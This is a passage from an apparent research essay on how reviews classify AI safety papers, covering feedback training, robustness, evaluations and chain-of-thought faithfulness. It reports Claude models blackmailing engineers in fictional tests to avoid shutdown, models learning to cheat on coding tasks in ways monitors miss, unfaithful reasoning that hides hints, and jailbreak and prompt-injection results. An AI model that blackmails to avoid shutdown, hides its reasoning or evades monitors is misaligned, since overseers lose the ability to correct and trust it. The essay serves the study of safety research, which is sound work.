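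Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, is harder to classify. In this method, a model evaluates outputs against a written list of principles. People can usually recognise an offensive reply or advice on committing a crime, so the AI judge mostly saves labour. It might one day judge work that people cannot, but then someone would have to make sure the judge was aligned. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI feedback therefore can't be a complete solution. They also cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

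Deliberative alignment, from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, raises the same difficulty. They teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. It would be strange to exclude a paper on refusing dangerous requests from a review that covers misuse, even though a person can generally tell whether the model should have refused. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) continues this line of work with a method that traces unsafe behaviour to the base model, the model before such training. Unsafe behaviour of this kind is also a safety problem, whether or not people can recognise it.

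### Trying it on newer work

Labs now write long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. The question about human judgement is too narrow to cover research on training models to follow such documents.

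*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, behavior that people can recognize as wrong without help. The team concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

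Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model from RLHF training gave even worse results, apparently because that model evaluated conduct poorly in this setting. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%.

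Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data. Because these conversations were so unlike the tests, the result is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

The study also supports the worry about hidden problems. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Most of these experiments trained models on example answers instead of using RLHF, so the danger comes from training on scenarios like the tests, regardless of the method.

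*Teaching Claude Why* is about AI systems acting against their developer's wishes, which is central to even the narrowest definitions of safety. The original question would exclude it, because people can easily judge the behaviour. That question misses a second way feedback fails, which is that a model may behave well in every case people rated and badly in cases nobody rated. Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental problems, and Christiano put it on a list of worthwhile research.

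In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution, then gave it further training that rewarded breaking the rules. The model easily learned to answer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and the constitution training only slightly slowed this learning. It also easily learned to cheat on programming tasks, and on some of them its cheating was harder for monitors to catch than the original model's.

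In the Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that later stage didn't deliberately reward misconduct. The two papers also differ on how much it helps to explain rules. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions that grounded the rules in a value and ones that didn't. This doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because they tested a much smaller model and varied the constitution instead of the example answers, but it suggests that the benefit may depend on how developers teach the reasons.

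In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) packaged this kind of training as a small add-on that developers can attach to a model and turn up or down. The add-on made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, especially in long conversations, although its training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Turning it up strengthens the defence but makes the model less willing to help with harmless requests. The add-on learned from machine-written documents rather than people's ratings of answers, so the category name "human feedback" no longer describes this research well.

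### A revised rule

A better rule would include a feedback paper if its main result concerns outputs that people can't judge, behaviour in situations the training didn't cover, or behaviour that later training might undo. It would also include a paper that directly reduces a harm within the review's scope, even if people can easily recognise that harm. It would exclude papers that only find a cheaper or more effective way to raise ratings.

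| Work | Original question | Revised rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Out | Out if only large-scale harms count, arguable otherwise |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | In | In |
| Constitutional AI | Probably out | In if the main result is less help with harms in scope |
| Deliberative alignment | Out | In, as protection against misuse |
| *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues) | Out | In, for behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
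| *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed and colleagues) | Out | In, for behaviour after later training |
| *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja) | Out | In, for resistance to unfamiliar attacks |

The revised rule admits most of the papers in the table because they are borderline cases chosen to test it. Its effect on the IAPS total would depend on how many of the 31 papers report only better ratings, and someone would have to read them to find out.

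The rule also gives an awkward result for the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues' experiments would fail it because contractors could easily recognise a backflip, even though the experiments helped to found this line of safety research. At the time, it was unclear whether a modern AI system could learn a complicated goal from a practical amount of human judgement. By 2022 developers knew that it could, so they could learn much less about safety from another demonstration on an easy task. The rule therefore suits reviews of recent papers, but a reviewer who goes back to 2017 should make an exception for the work that first showed the method could succeed.

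## Robustness and evaluations

Resistance to jailbreaks, the reason one of the feedback papers was included, is a form of robustness. Robustness and safety evaluations account for 19 of the 80 papers in the IAPS review. The terms "robustness" and "evaluation" also cover a lot of ordinary engineering, such as helping a camera recognise objects in fog or ranking chatbots by their exam results. A reviewer who includes everything described by either term will count work that has little to do with safety.

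### Three problems called robustness

A system may fail in conditions unlike its training data. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A sign may lean, be partly hidden or appear on an LED panel, and a car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Models trained on enormous amounts of driving data still get unusual road scenes wrong. The paper also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

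Other research studies adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. Much of it tests image classifiers against attackers who must keep the size of the pixel change *δ* below a small limit *ε* (‖*δ*‖ₚ < *ε*), so that the altered image stays close to the original. The limit makes defences easy to compare, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn against concentrating on it, because real attackers have no reason to respect it. For example, someone trying to get malware past a detector doesn't care whether it resembles a particular harmless program.

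With chatbots, robustness usually means refusing harmful requests even when users try to get around the safeguards. Unlike an image classifier, which fails by giving a wrong answer, a chatbot may fail by giving a correct answer to someone who means to misuse it.

### Why reviewers treat them differently

Hendrycks and colleagues, who included researchers from Google and OpenAI, named robustness as one of four main problems in machine learning safety, alongside monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They argued that rare events can do extreme damage, and that companies have reasons to make their products fairly robust but little reason to prepare for events outside anyone's experience. They also wanted researchers to start early, since defences need years of scrutiny. As a comparison, they cited a proof of the four colour theorem that passed peer review and stood for years before anyone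 found the flaw.

Delaney and colleagues add a reason that applies to advanced AI in particular. Many plans for keeping AI systems under control rely on one system to check another's work, and the check is useless if the system being checked can manipulate the one checking it.

Riedel and Deibel were more selective. Their rule for identifying safety research, which Alex and colleagues reprint in full, does not count every paper on adversarial examples, because such papers are "motivated by capabilities and near-term safety". It also generally excludes work on the safety of autonomous vehicles, so most of the research on stop signs would not count. This account of motives is plausible for the literature as a whole, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide on a single paper, since the rule can still include papers motivated by concern about transformative AI.

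Silva and Oduro classify adversarial robustness research as safety when the system is a large language model or an agent, and as reliability when it is a narrow vision model. They do this to keep general reliability gains out of the safety count. Under this rule, their data include 127 safety papers on adversarial robustness and 422 on red-teaming, which together make up a quarter of the safety class.

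A reader can often apply that rule from the title alone, which helps with a corpus of 69,290 papers. But it sorts papers by the kind of model, and the kind of model doesn't determine the danger. A narrow model may be all that keeps intruders out of a building or a computer network, while a method that helps a shopping chatbot cope with hostile customers could count as safety research although little depends on it. A language model also had trouble applying the rule. One author checked 30 papers that two models had disagreed about keeping. The study's model had wrongly kept 18 of them, including some about the security of narrow models.

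The SSRC review by Strauss and colleagues has no robustness category. It puts robustness to minor changes under "testing and evaluation" and adversarial attacks under "privacy and security". Comparing the ten robustness papers in the IAPS review with a figure from the SSRC review would therefore require sorting the papers again.

Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to the stricter reviewers than you would expect from their list of four problems. Their definition of machine learning safety emphasizes long-term risks and rare, extreme ones, and they ask for tests with drastic changes in conditions instead of mild ones. A paper on robustness to slightly blurred photographs wouldn't obviously qualify under that definition.

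### Asking what failure the paper prevents

To decide whether a paper counts as safety research, a reviewer can write one sentence describing the failure its experiments made rarer and who that failure would hurt. The paper counts if that harm is within the review's scope. This is more direct than judging by the type of system or the authors' motives, which are indirect evidence of what would go wrong without the work.

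If a classifier fails on blurred photographs, it mislabels some pictures, and that description identifies no one who is harmed. If a chatbot safeguard fails, a user might get help with a biological weapon, which is within the scope of any review. A more robust malware detector falls in between. A review of all harms would include it, but a review of only large-scale harms would include it only if the paper concerned systems whose failure could do damage on that scale.

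This rule separates papers on coping with altered text from papers on resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues' data also support a distinction between the two, since models with greater general capability coped better with altered text but did not resist jailbreaks better.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for techniques moving between fields. In adversarial training, for instance, developers generate inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Improving this technique on image classifiers might have made later chatbots safer, but the rule doesn't count that benefit. Counting possible later uses, however, would let in almost any robustness paper. A reviewer could reasonably make an exception for work that introduced a technique, such as the first experiments on human feedback.

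### Content classifiers

A content classifier is a separate model that reads what a user asks and what a chatbot answers, and flags harmful material. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described one that Meta released for other developers. They built it from the smallest Llama 2 model and trained it to recognise six kinds of content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning.

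The Llama Guard paper mainly helps to prevent everyday harms, which puts it inside the SSRC review's scope and outside the IAPS review's. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's staff labelled, 166 (about 1.2%) fell into the weapons category, which also covers guns and explosives, and 3,915 fell into criminal planning. The team compared Llama Guard with other tools on public tests of toxic language and content moderation. A reviewer who skimmed the definitions might still count the paper as protection against catastrophe, because the weapons category mentions biological agents and chemical weapons.

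Developers can also give Llama Guard different categories in its instructions, without retraining it, so they could set it to look only for help with biological weapons. That makes the tool more useful, but it shouldn't change how a reviewer classifies the paper, because the team didn't test how well Llama Guard would detect such help.

Anthropic's classifiers address a narrower danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced refusals to 0.05% with a system that needed one-fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design of their own. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system.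 None found a single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

Both papers pass the test easily, though much of the second paper's progress is in cost and convenience. Lowering a safeguard's cost doesn't stop more misuse by itself, but it can let a company keep the safeguard running. Cunningham and colleagues say that the costs of the first version had limited its practical use. They also measured whether the protection held up. A paper that reported only the savings would have a much weaker claim to being safety research.

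Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is an example of that weaker kind. When the company launched its model Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, so that people could ask about their symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The safeguard prevents catastrophic misuse, but the failure that the update prevents is turning away harmless questions, so by the rule the update isn't safety research. Strauss and colleagues would probably leave it out too, because they exclude product promotions.

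Strauss and colleagues would otherwise welcome work of this kind. They complain that alignment researchers tie safety to the model itself and neglect the moderation, filtering and security systems around it. A reviewer who counted only changes to a model's training as safety research would miss work on these systems.

### Security benchmarks

Meta has also published a series of tests called CyberSecEval, which shows why a reviewer sometimes has to apply the rule to parts of a paper. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) measured two different kinds of failure in seven models. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30% of the test cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks.

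The request tests measure misuse, which even a narrow review covers. Insecure code is closer to a product defect, because the user means no harm but gets a program that an attacker could later exploit. A review limited to large-scale risks would probably leave it out. However, the team found that models with stronger coding ability were more likely to write insecure code. Since better models don't automatically fix the problem, work that reduces it is hard to dismiss as capabilities research.

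*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) added tests of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source leads a model to act against its instructions. Between 26% and 41% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The paper also tested how well models could exploit software vulnerabilities, which measures skill rather than obedience. It concluded that "further work is needed for LLMs to become proficient at exploit generation". This is odd wording for a paper about security risks, because proficiency is the danger. Perhaps this meant only that models weren't yet good at writing exploits, though they have since become so.

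In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers used the suite to assess the company's own Llama 3 models, tested how much the model helped human participants, and released safeguards that measurably reduced several of the risks. A reviewer could count the paper as an evaluation or as a defence.

The table applies the rule to the main cases, and to two invented ones.

| Work | Failure it prevents or measures | If only large-scale harms count | If all harms count |
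| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier that copes with blur (invented) | Wrong labels on pictures | Out | In only if a wrong label would hurt someone |
| Malware detector that is harder to evade (invented) | Malicious software gets through | Depends on what it protects | In |
| *Llama Guard* (Inan and colleagues) | Mostly everyday harmful content | Out | In |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | In | In |
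| Fable 5 biology update (Anthropic) | Harmless questions turned away | Out | Out, unless unhelpfulness is a harm |
| *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, code suggestions | Insecure software | Probably out | In |
| *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, attack requests | Help with cyberattacks | In | In |

### Three kinds of evaluation

The skill test and the obedience test in CyberSecEval 2 belong to different kinds of evaluation, and reviews treat the kinds differently.

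- General capability benchmarks measure how well a model does useful tasks, such as answering science questions or writing programs. Developers use them to compare products and track progress.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something seriously harmful if someone asked it to, or if it tried. Examples are designing a biological weapon and copying itself to a new server.
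- Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model actually does when it has a choice. The tests in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers are of this kind, and so are tests of faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

A model can be capable of harm without ever being inclined to cause it, or inclined to cause harm before it is capable of doing so. A developer who tests only for capability or only for inclination could therefore miss a danger.

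Delaney and colleagues count tests of dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies as safety evaluations. They exclude general benchmarks and the large body of work that tests models for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations. That leaves nine papers, or 11% of their total. The figure understates research on tendencies, because a study of whether models seek power or deceive people may fall under "power-seeking tendencies" or "honest AI" instead, which have three papers each.

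Strauss and colleagues define "testing and evaluation" far more broadly, including performance benchmarking and audits, and covering capabilities and flaws as well as risks. Their keyword filter also accepts any generative AI paper with a word such as "evaluation", "benchmarking" or "testing" in its title or abstract. Many ordinary machine learning papers use these words, and about half of their papers passed the filter. A language model then rejected most of those, but a benchmark of factual accuracy could still be included because the review also counts reliability research.

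This helps explain why Strauss and colleagues find company research concentrated in two areas, one of which is testing and evaluation. Some of that concentration must be real, since companies do test their models heavily. But the category mixes tests for weapons knowledge with ordinary performance tests, so its size is a poor measure of work on dangerous capabilities. Strauss and colleagues don't report how many papers are of each kind, though they estimate that only 15% to 35% deal substantively with models in use.

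Very few safety papers at conferences are about tests for dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro found 11 among 2,182, compared with 91 on evaluating harm and trustworthiness in general. Delaney and colleagues found nine at just three companies in two and a half years, though their count includes some tests of tendencies. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints and industry reports. They also excluded conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test would often appear, so their count is probably too low even for conferences.

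### Whether evaluations speed up capabilities

Evaluations may help developers build more capable models. Testers use elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance out of a model before judging whether it is dangerous, because a weaker test could give false reassurance if somebody later found a way to get more out of the same model. But the techniques may work just as well for a company that wants a better product. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on whether models can copy themselves and survive without help may advance AI's ability to act independently.

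The other reason is that machine learning researchers make faster progress when they have a clear number to improve. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason and colleagues, 2025) is an example. Part of the fourth version of CyberSecEval, it tests skills needed in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Models answer multiple-choice questions about reports on malicious software and the groups that spread it. No model came close to a perfect score, and the paper concluded that researchers should do more to tune models for this work.

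*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes one team that took up the invitation, using the benchmark's questions about threat reports to score security models it had trained. It skipped the malware questions because their prompts ran to as many as 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and its models had trained on at most 8,000 at a time. The team used the benchmark only to measure capability.

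The speed-up is arguably welcome here because the skill is defensive. A public test of how well models attack computers would equally help people building attack tools. It is hard to say how much difference either test makes, because better general coding skills would probably have improved the models' scores anyway.

The reply to both arguments is that developers can't responsibly decide whether to release a model without knowing what it can do. The companies' safety frameworks base precautions on the results of tests for these capabilities. For example, Anthropic says its assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all biology questions at launch. This let it release the model for other uses. Anthropic says all the safeguards together were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.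 Without the assessments, the company would have had to choose between holding back the whole model and taking an unknown risk.

That is a good argument for running the tests but a weaker one for publishing everything about them, since a company can act on a result without revealing how it got the best performance out of the model. The people who check the company's work need the details, but not all of them need the details to be public.

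The reply also suggests classifying evaluations by what a developer would do after a worrying result. If the developer would delay the model, restrict it or fix a harmful behaviour, the evaluation is safety research. If the only response to a bad score would be to train the model to do better at the task, the evaluation is a capability benchmark.

### Three recent evaluations under both reviews

CyberSOCEval, the Fable 5 biology assessments and the blackmail tests in *Teaching Claude Why* are each a different kind of evaluation. The table leaves out the dates and companies that the reviews covered.

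| Evaluation | What it measures | IAPS review | SSRC review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CyberSOCEval* | Useful skill in defending computers | Out | Probably in, as performance benchmarking |
| Biology assessments of Fable 5 | Dangerous capability | In by subject, but only if Anthropic published them as a paper | In by subject, but not if they appear only in a system card or product announcement |
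| Blackmail tests in *Teaching Claude Why* | Behavioural tendency | In, but probably under another category | In, probably under alignment |

CyberSOCEval is a capability benchmark under the rule, because a low score is a reason to train the model further. Anthropic's list of what its cyber safeguards should and shouldn't block supports this reading. It classes log analysis, security operations centre work and reverse-engineering malware as benign uses with little or no chance of abuse. The best argument for counting CyberSOCEval as safety research is that better defences protect society from AI-enabled attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues count such work, known as systemic safety, as safety research, but Delaney and colleagues do not.

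The biology assessments are the clearest safety research of the three, since the result changed how Anthropic released the model. Yet both reviews might miss them because of where the company reported them. Both reviews would include the blackmail tests, but as part of a paper whose main result concerns training, so a single-label rule would not count them under evaluation.

Tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself are harder to classify, because the ability they measure could both speed up progress and increase the risk of losing control of it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that many dangerous capabilities are also useful, since skill at planning a long series of tasks helps a model both do useful work and evade oversight. They would presumably include such a test if the skill was presented as a danger, while the SSRC definition could include it either way. A sentence about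 risk in the introduction proves little, so a reviewer should look for a stated level of performance at which the developer would take some precaution.

### Whether system cards count

Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards from their count but use them as evidence elsewhere, observing that companies acknowledge the risk of persuasion in the cards without describing matching safeguards. Delaney and colleagues give no rule for system cards. They count only papers and let each company decide what is a paper, so a system card might count for one lab and not for another.

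Excluding system cards penalises labs that report their tests there. Strauss and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind that tested models for persuasion, cyber skills and the ability to spread by themselves, and scored persuasion as the highest risk. These tests can count because DeepMind published them in a paper, but the same tests from another lab would not count if it described them only in a system card.

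Counting every system card as safety research can overstate how much research a lab has done. A lab that released six models in a year and ran the same tests on each would gain six items without having learned anything new about how to test. A single card may also report on biology, cyberattacks, deception and bias, so allowing only one label per item would leave most of those topics unrecorded.

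A fairer method is to count each test rather than each document. The reviewer would credit a lab when it first describes a new test or a substantial improvement to an old one, whether in a paper, a blog post or a system card. Later runs of the same test would go in a separate column as safety practice. This takes more work because someone has to read long documents and compare them with earlier ones. But a funder deciding whether to pay for new evaluation methods could then use the first column, while someone checking whether a company tests its models before release could use the second.

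## Studies of whether stated reasoning is faithful

Faithfulness tests measure a behavioural tendency, but reviewers disagree about whether they are evaluations, or even safety research. The tests concern chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a user hints that the answer to a chemistry question is B. If the model picks B because of the hint but writes a chemical argument for it, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if the argument is sound. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls such reasoning "plausible", a term it takes from Agarwal and colleagues.

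### Why three fields claim the work

Capabilities researchers study chain of thought because it raises scores. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the technique raised a model's accuracy on algebra word problems from 28% to 43%. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering.

Lanham and colleagues, almost all of whom worked at Anthropic, introduce their paper in terms of explainability, the effort to give users the reasons for a decision. Their example is medicine, where a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis needs to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Their abstract doesn't mention safety.

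The safety claim is that overseers could catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer could then block the action or have somebody review it. Models that exploit flaws in their training or sabotage a task often write explicitly in their reasoning that they are doing so, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehavior than one that sees only the model's actions.

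### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant, trained with RLHF, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of the model's reasoning, averaging four sentences each. They then changed the reasoning in four ways to see whether the answer changed.

| Change | Possibility it tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
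| Cut the reasoning off early | The model had already settled on its answer | The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores what it has written | Almost the same ranking of question sets |
| Reword the reasoning | The exact phrasing carries hidden information | Accuracy stayed about the same |
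| Replace the reasoning with dots | The model benefits only from extra computing time | No gain in accuracy |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

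The low figures for school science are less worrying than they look. On the easiest set, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. If a model already knows an answer, explaining it afterwards is not necessarily misleading.

The model's reliance on its reasoning also didn't always match how much the reasoning helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more for these questions than for any other set except algebra. This suggests that the experiment measured something other than a gain in capability, which helps in classifying the paper.

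On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. The same figures could mean that larger models need the reasoning less, which fits a further experiment on addition, where models relied on reasoning less as they grew and more as the sums got harder. Under either interpretation, ordinary progress in capabilities didn't make the reasoning more faithful.

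The team acknowledges that it could not independently observe the model's real reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank, whom *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites, object that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. This objection is more damaging to explainability than to safety, because a patient wants the true reason for a diagnosis, while someone monitoring a model can use text that reliably correlates with its behaviour.

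### Planting a hint

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* avoids part of this problem by planting a known influence. Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) describes the method and these results in *Lie to Me*.

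These percentages leave out questions on which the hint made no difference. If a model saw 100 hints, followed 40 of them and admitted using 10 of those, its rate would be 25%, not 10%. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that hints usually sway the model.

Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long chain is not a sign that the reasoning is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models only modestly more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

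Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 498 questions. They acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints about consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited them to agree with the user (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. This is compatible with the findings of Lanham and colleagues, who measured how much models rely on their reasoning rather than whether they acknowledge an influence.

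The results depend on how researchers grade the text. In Young's data, three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the gap between Claude and DeepSeek-R1 in the Anthropic study, so comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. That may be right, but the difference could also arise because short answers to multiple-choice questions leave out most details.

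Hint studies can detect only influences that the researchers planted. They provide little evidence about what a model's stated reasoning leaves out when nobody knows the true cause of its answer.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Korbak and colleagues argue that overseers need monitorability, meaning that a monitor can learn enough from the reasoning to notice misbehaviour, and that this doesn't require complete faithfulness. They call faithfulness tests a proxy for monitorability, and criticise the tests for mostly using simple questions and for not separating models that need to reason in writing from models that merely tend to.

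The distinction matters because of how transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, work. Information moves through the layers in one direction, and the model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing text. So a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text. If the most dangerous actions take that much planning, some of the planning should be visible. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to understand the visible planning, that the incriminating part may not appear, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. They recommend monitoring as one safeguard among several and ask developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards.

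In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate models' reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly. The researchers say the ratings describe how models reason by default and can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

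*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to study the effect of training a model to reason more briefly. It combines legibility and coverage into a score out of 4. After 200 steps of this training, the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. The drops are modest, but they came from a routine way of saving money, not from an attempt to hide anything.

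Other recent work uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In an intervention test, researchers change a model's input, measure whether its behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the change from the model's reasoning. In a process test, the monitor must identify the steps the model took, such as the intermediate results in a proof. The score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

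*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies these tests to DiffusionGemma, an unusual relative of Google's Gemma models, and finds it about as monitorable as the corresponding ordinary model. The two scored similarly even though DiffusionGemma reasons more briefly and Guan and colleagues had found longer reasoning easier to monitor. One type of test gave no result because the model never misbehaved on the only public dataset of that type. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports the same tests on Beam, a newly developed model, with 30 responses for each version of a prompt. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests and on one of the intervention tests.

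These studies may become less useful. Anwar and colleagues note that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which casts doubt on how long monitors can rely on written reasoning.

### The hardest case: *Let's Verify Step by Step*

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) compared two kinds of feedback for training models to solve mathematics problems. Outcome supervision is based only on the final answer, and process supervision is based on each step. Two mistakes that cancel out therefore go unnoticed under outcome supervision but count as errors under process supervision. Process supervision produced better results in mathematics, and OpenAI presented the work partly as alignment research.

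Judged by its stated motive, the paper qualifies at least partly as safety research, and the motive is reasonable. People can't check the outcome of some tasks, such as a plan that will take years to play out, but they may be able to check the steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision might make models reason more safely and help people supervise such tasks. The paper probably fails the stricter test, which asks whether somebody would have written it without any concern about safety, because any company that sells a model for mathematics or programming would want to know which feedback works better.

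The paper's content also gives reasons for and against classifying it as safety research. It compares two ways to supervise a model, so on its face it is about supervision. But the experiment measured how many problems the model got right, and didn't test whether process supervision helps people oversee work whose outcome they can't judge.

It also did not test faithfulness. Process supervision rewards valid steps, but a valid step may have played no part in how the model reached its answer. Young makes a similar point when calling for research on whether each step is "honest, not merely correct".

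The immediate effect was a gain in capability. The effect on safety could be positive or negative. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how models decide, and they want more research on this trade-off.

On balance, a reviewer who requires safety to be a paper's main result should exclude *Let's Verify Step by Step* and record it as dual-use. A history of the field could include it as an exception, along with the first experiments on human feedback, but not later papers that use step-by-step feedback to raise mathematics scores.

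### Where the reviews put such papers

Delaney and colleagues discuss faithfulness under "honest AI", a category with three papers. They say that written reasoning makes it easier to check a model's honesty, because one can see whether the answer follows logically from the reasoning. They also note, citing Lanham and colleagues, that the reasoning may not be faithful. Moving one paper from "honest AI" to "safety evaluations" would shrink the first category by a third and enlarge the second by a ninth.

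A faithfulness paper could fit three of Strauss and colleagues' categories. They define interpretability to include "clarifying decision-making processes", alignment to include deception by models, and testing to include assessments of a model's behaviours and flaws. They give each paper a single label, so a faithfulness paper would count in only one category.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is one of the best-known lab papers on whether stated reasoning is faithful, but its title and abstract contain none of the words on Strauss and colleagues' keyword list. Their filter would have rejected it unless they had saved a different summary from Anthropic's website.

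Silva and Oduro classify interpretability as safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason. They put explanations produced after the fact under reliability, and explanations for the people affected under ethics. A study of whether a chatbot's stated reasons are genuine relates to all three categories. Their second stage drops papers in which safety is a minor topic, which could remove a paper whose abstract never mentions safety.

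Of 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as explainability, Silva and Oduro's first stage classified 44.5% as reliability, 19.2% as safety, 18.3% as ethics and 18% as general machine learning. Most of these papers are probably not about chain of thought, but the spread shows that a reader can infer little about the subject from the size of the safety class.

The joint paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, of whom 23 worked at the four main labs: 11 at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Its two lead authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Delaney and colleagues' rule would therefore credit the paper to a lab only if that lab had posted it on its website. Fractional authorship would give DeepMind 0.27 of a paper, OpenAI 0.15, Anthropic 0.12 and Meta 0.02.

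### A rule for papers about reasoning

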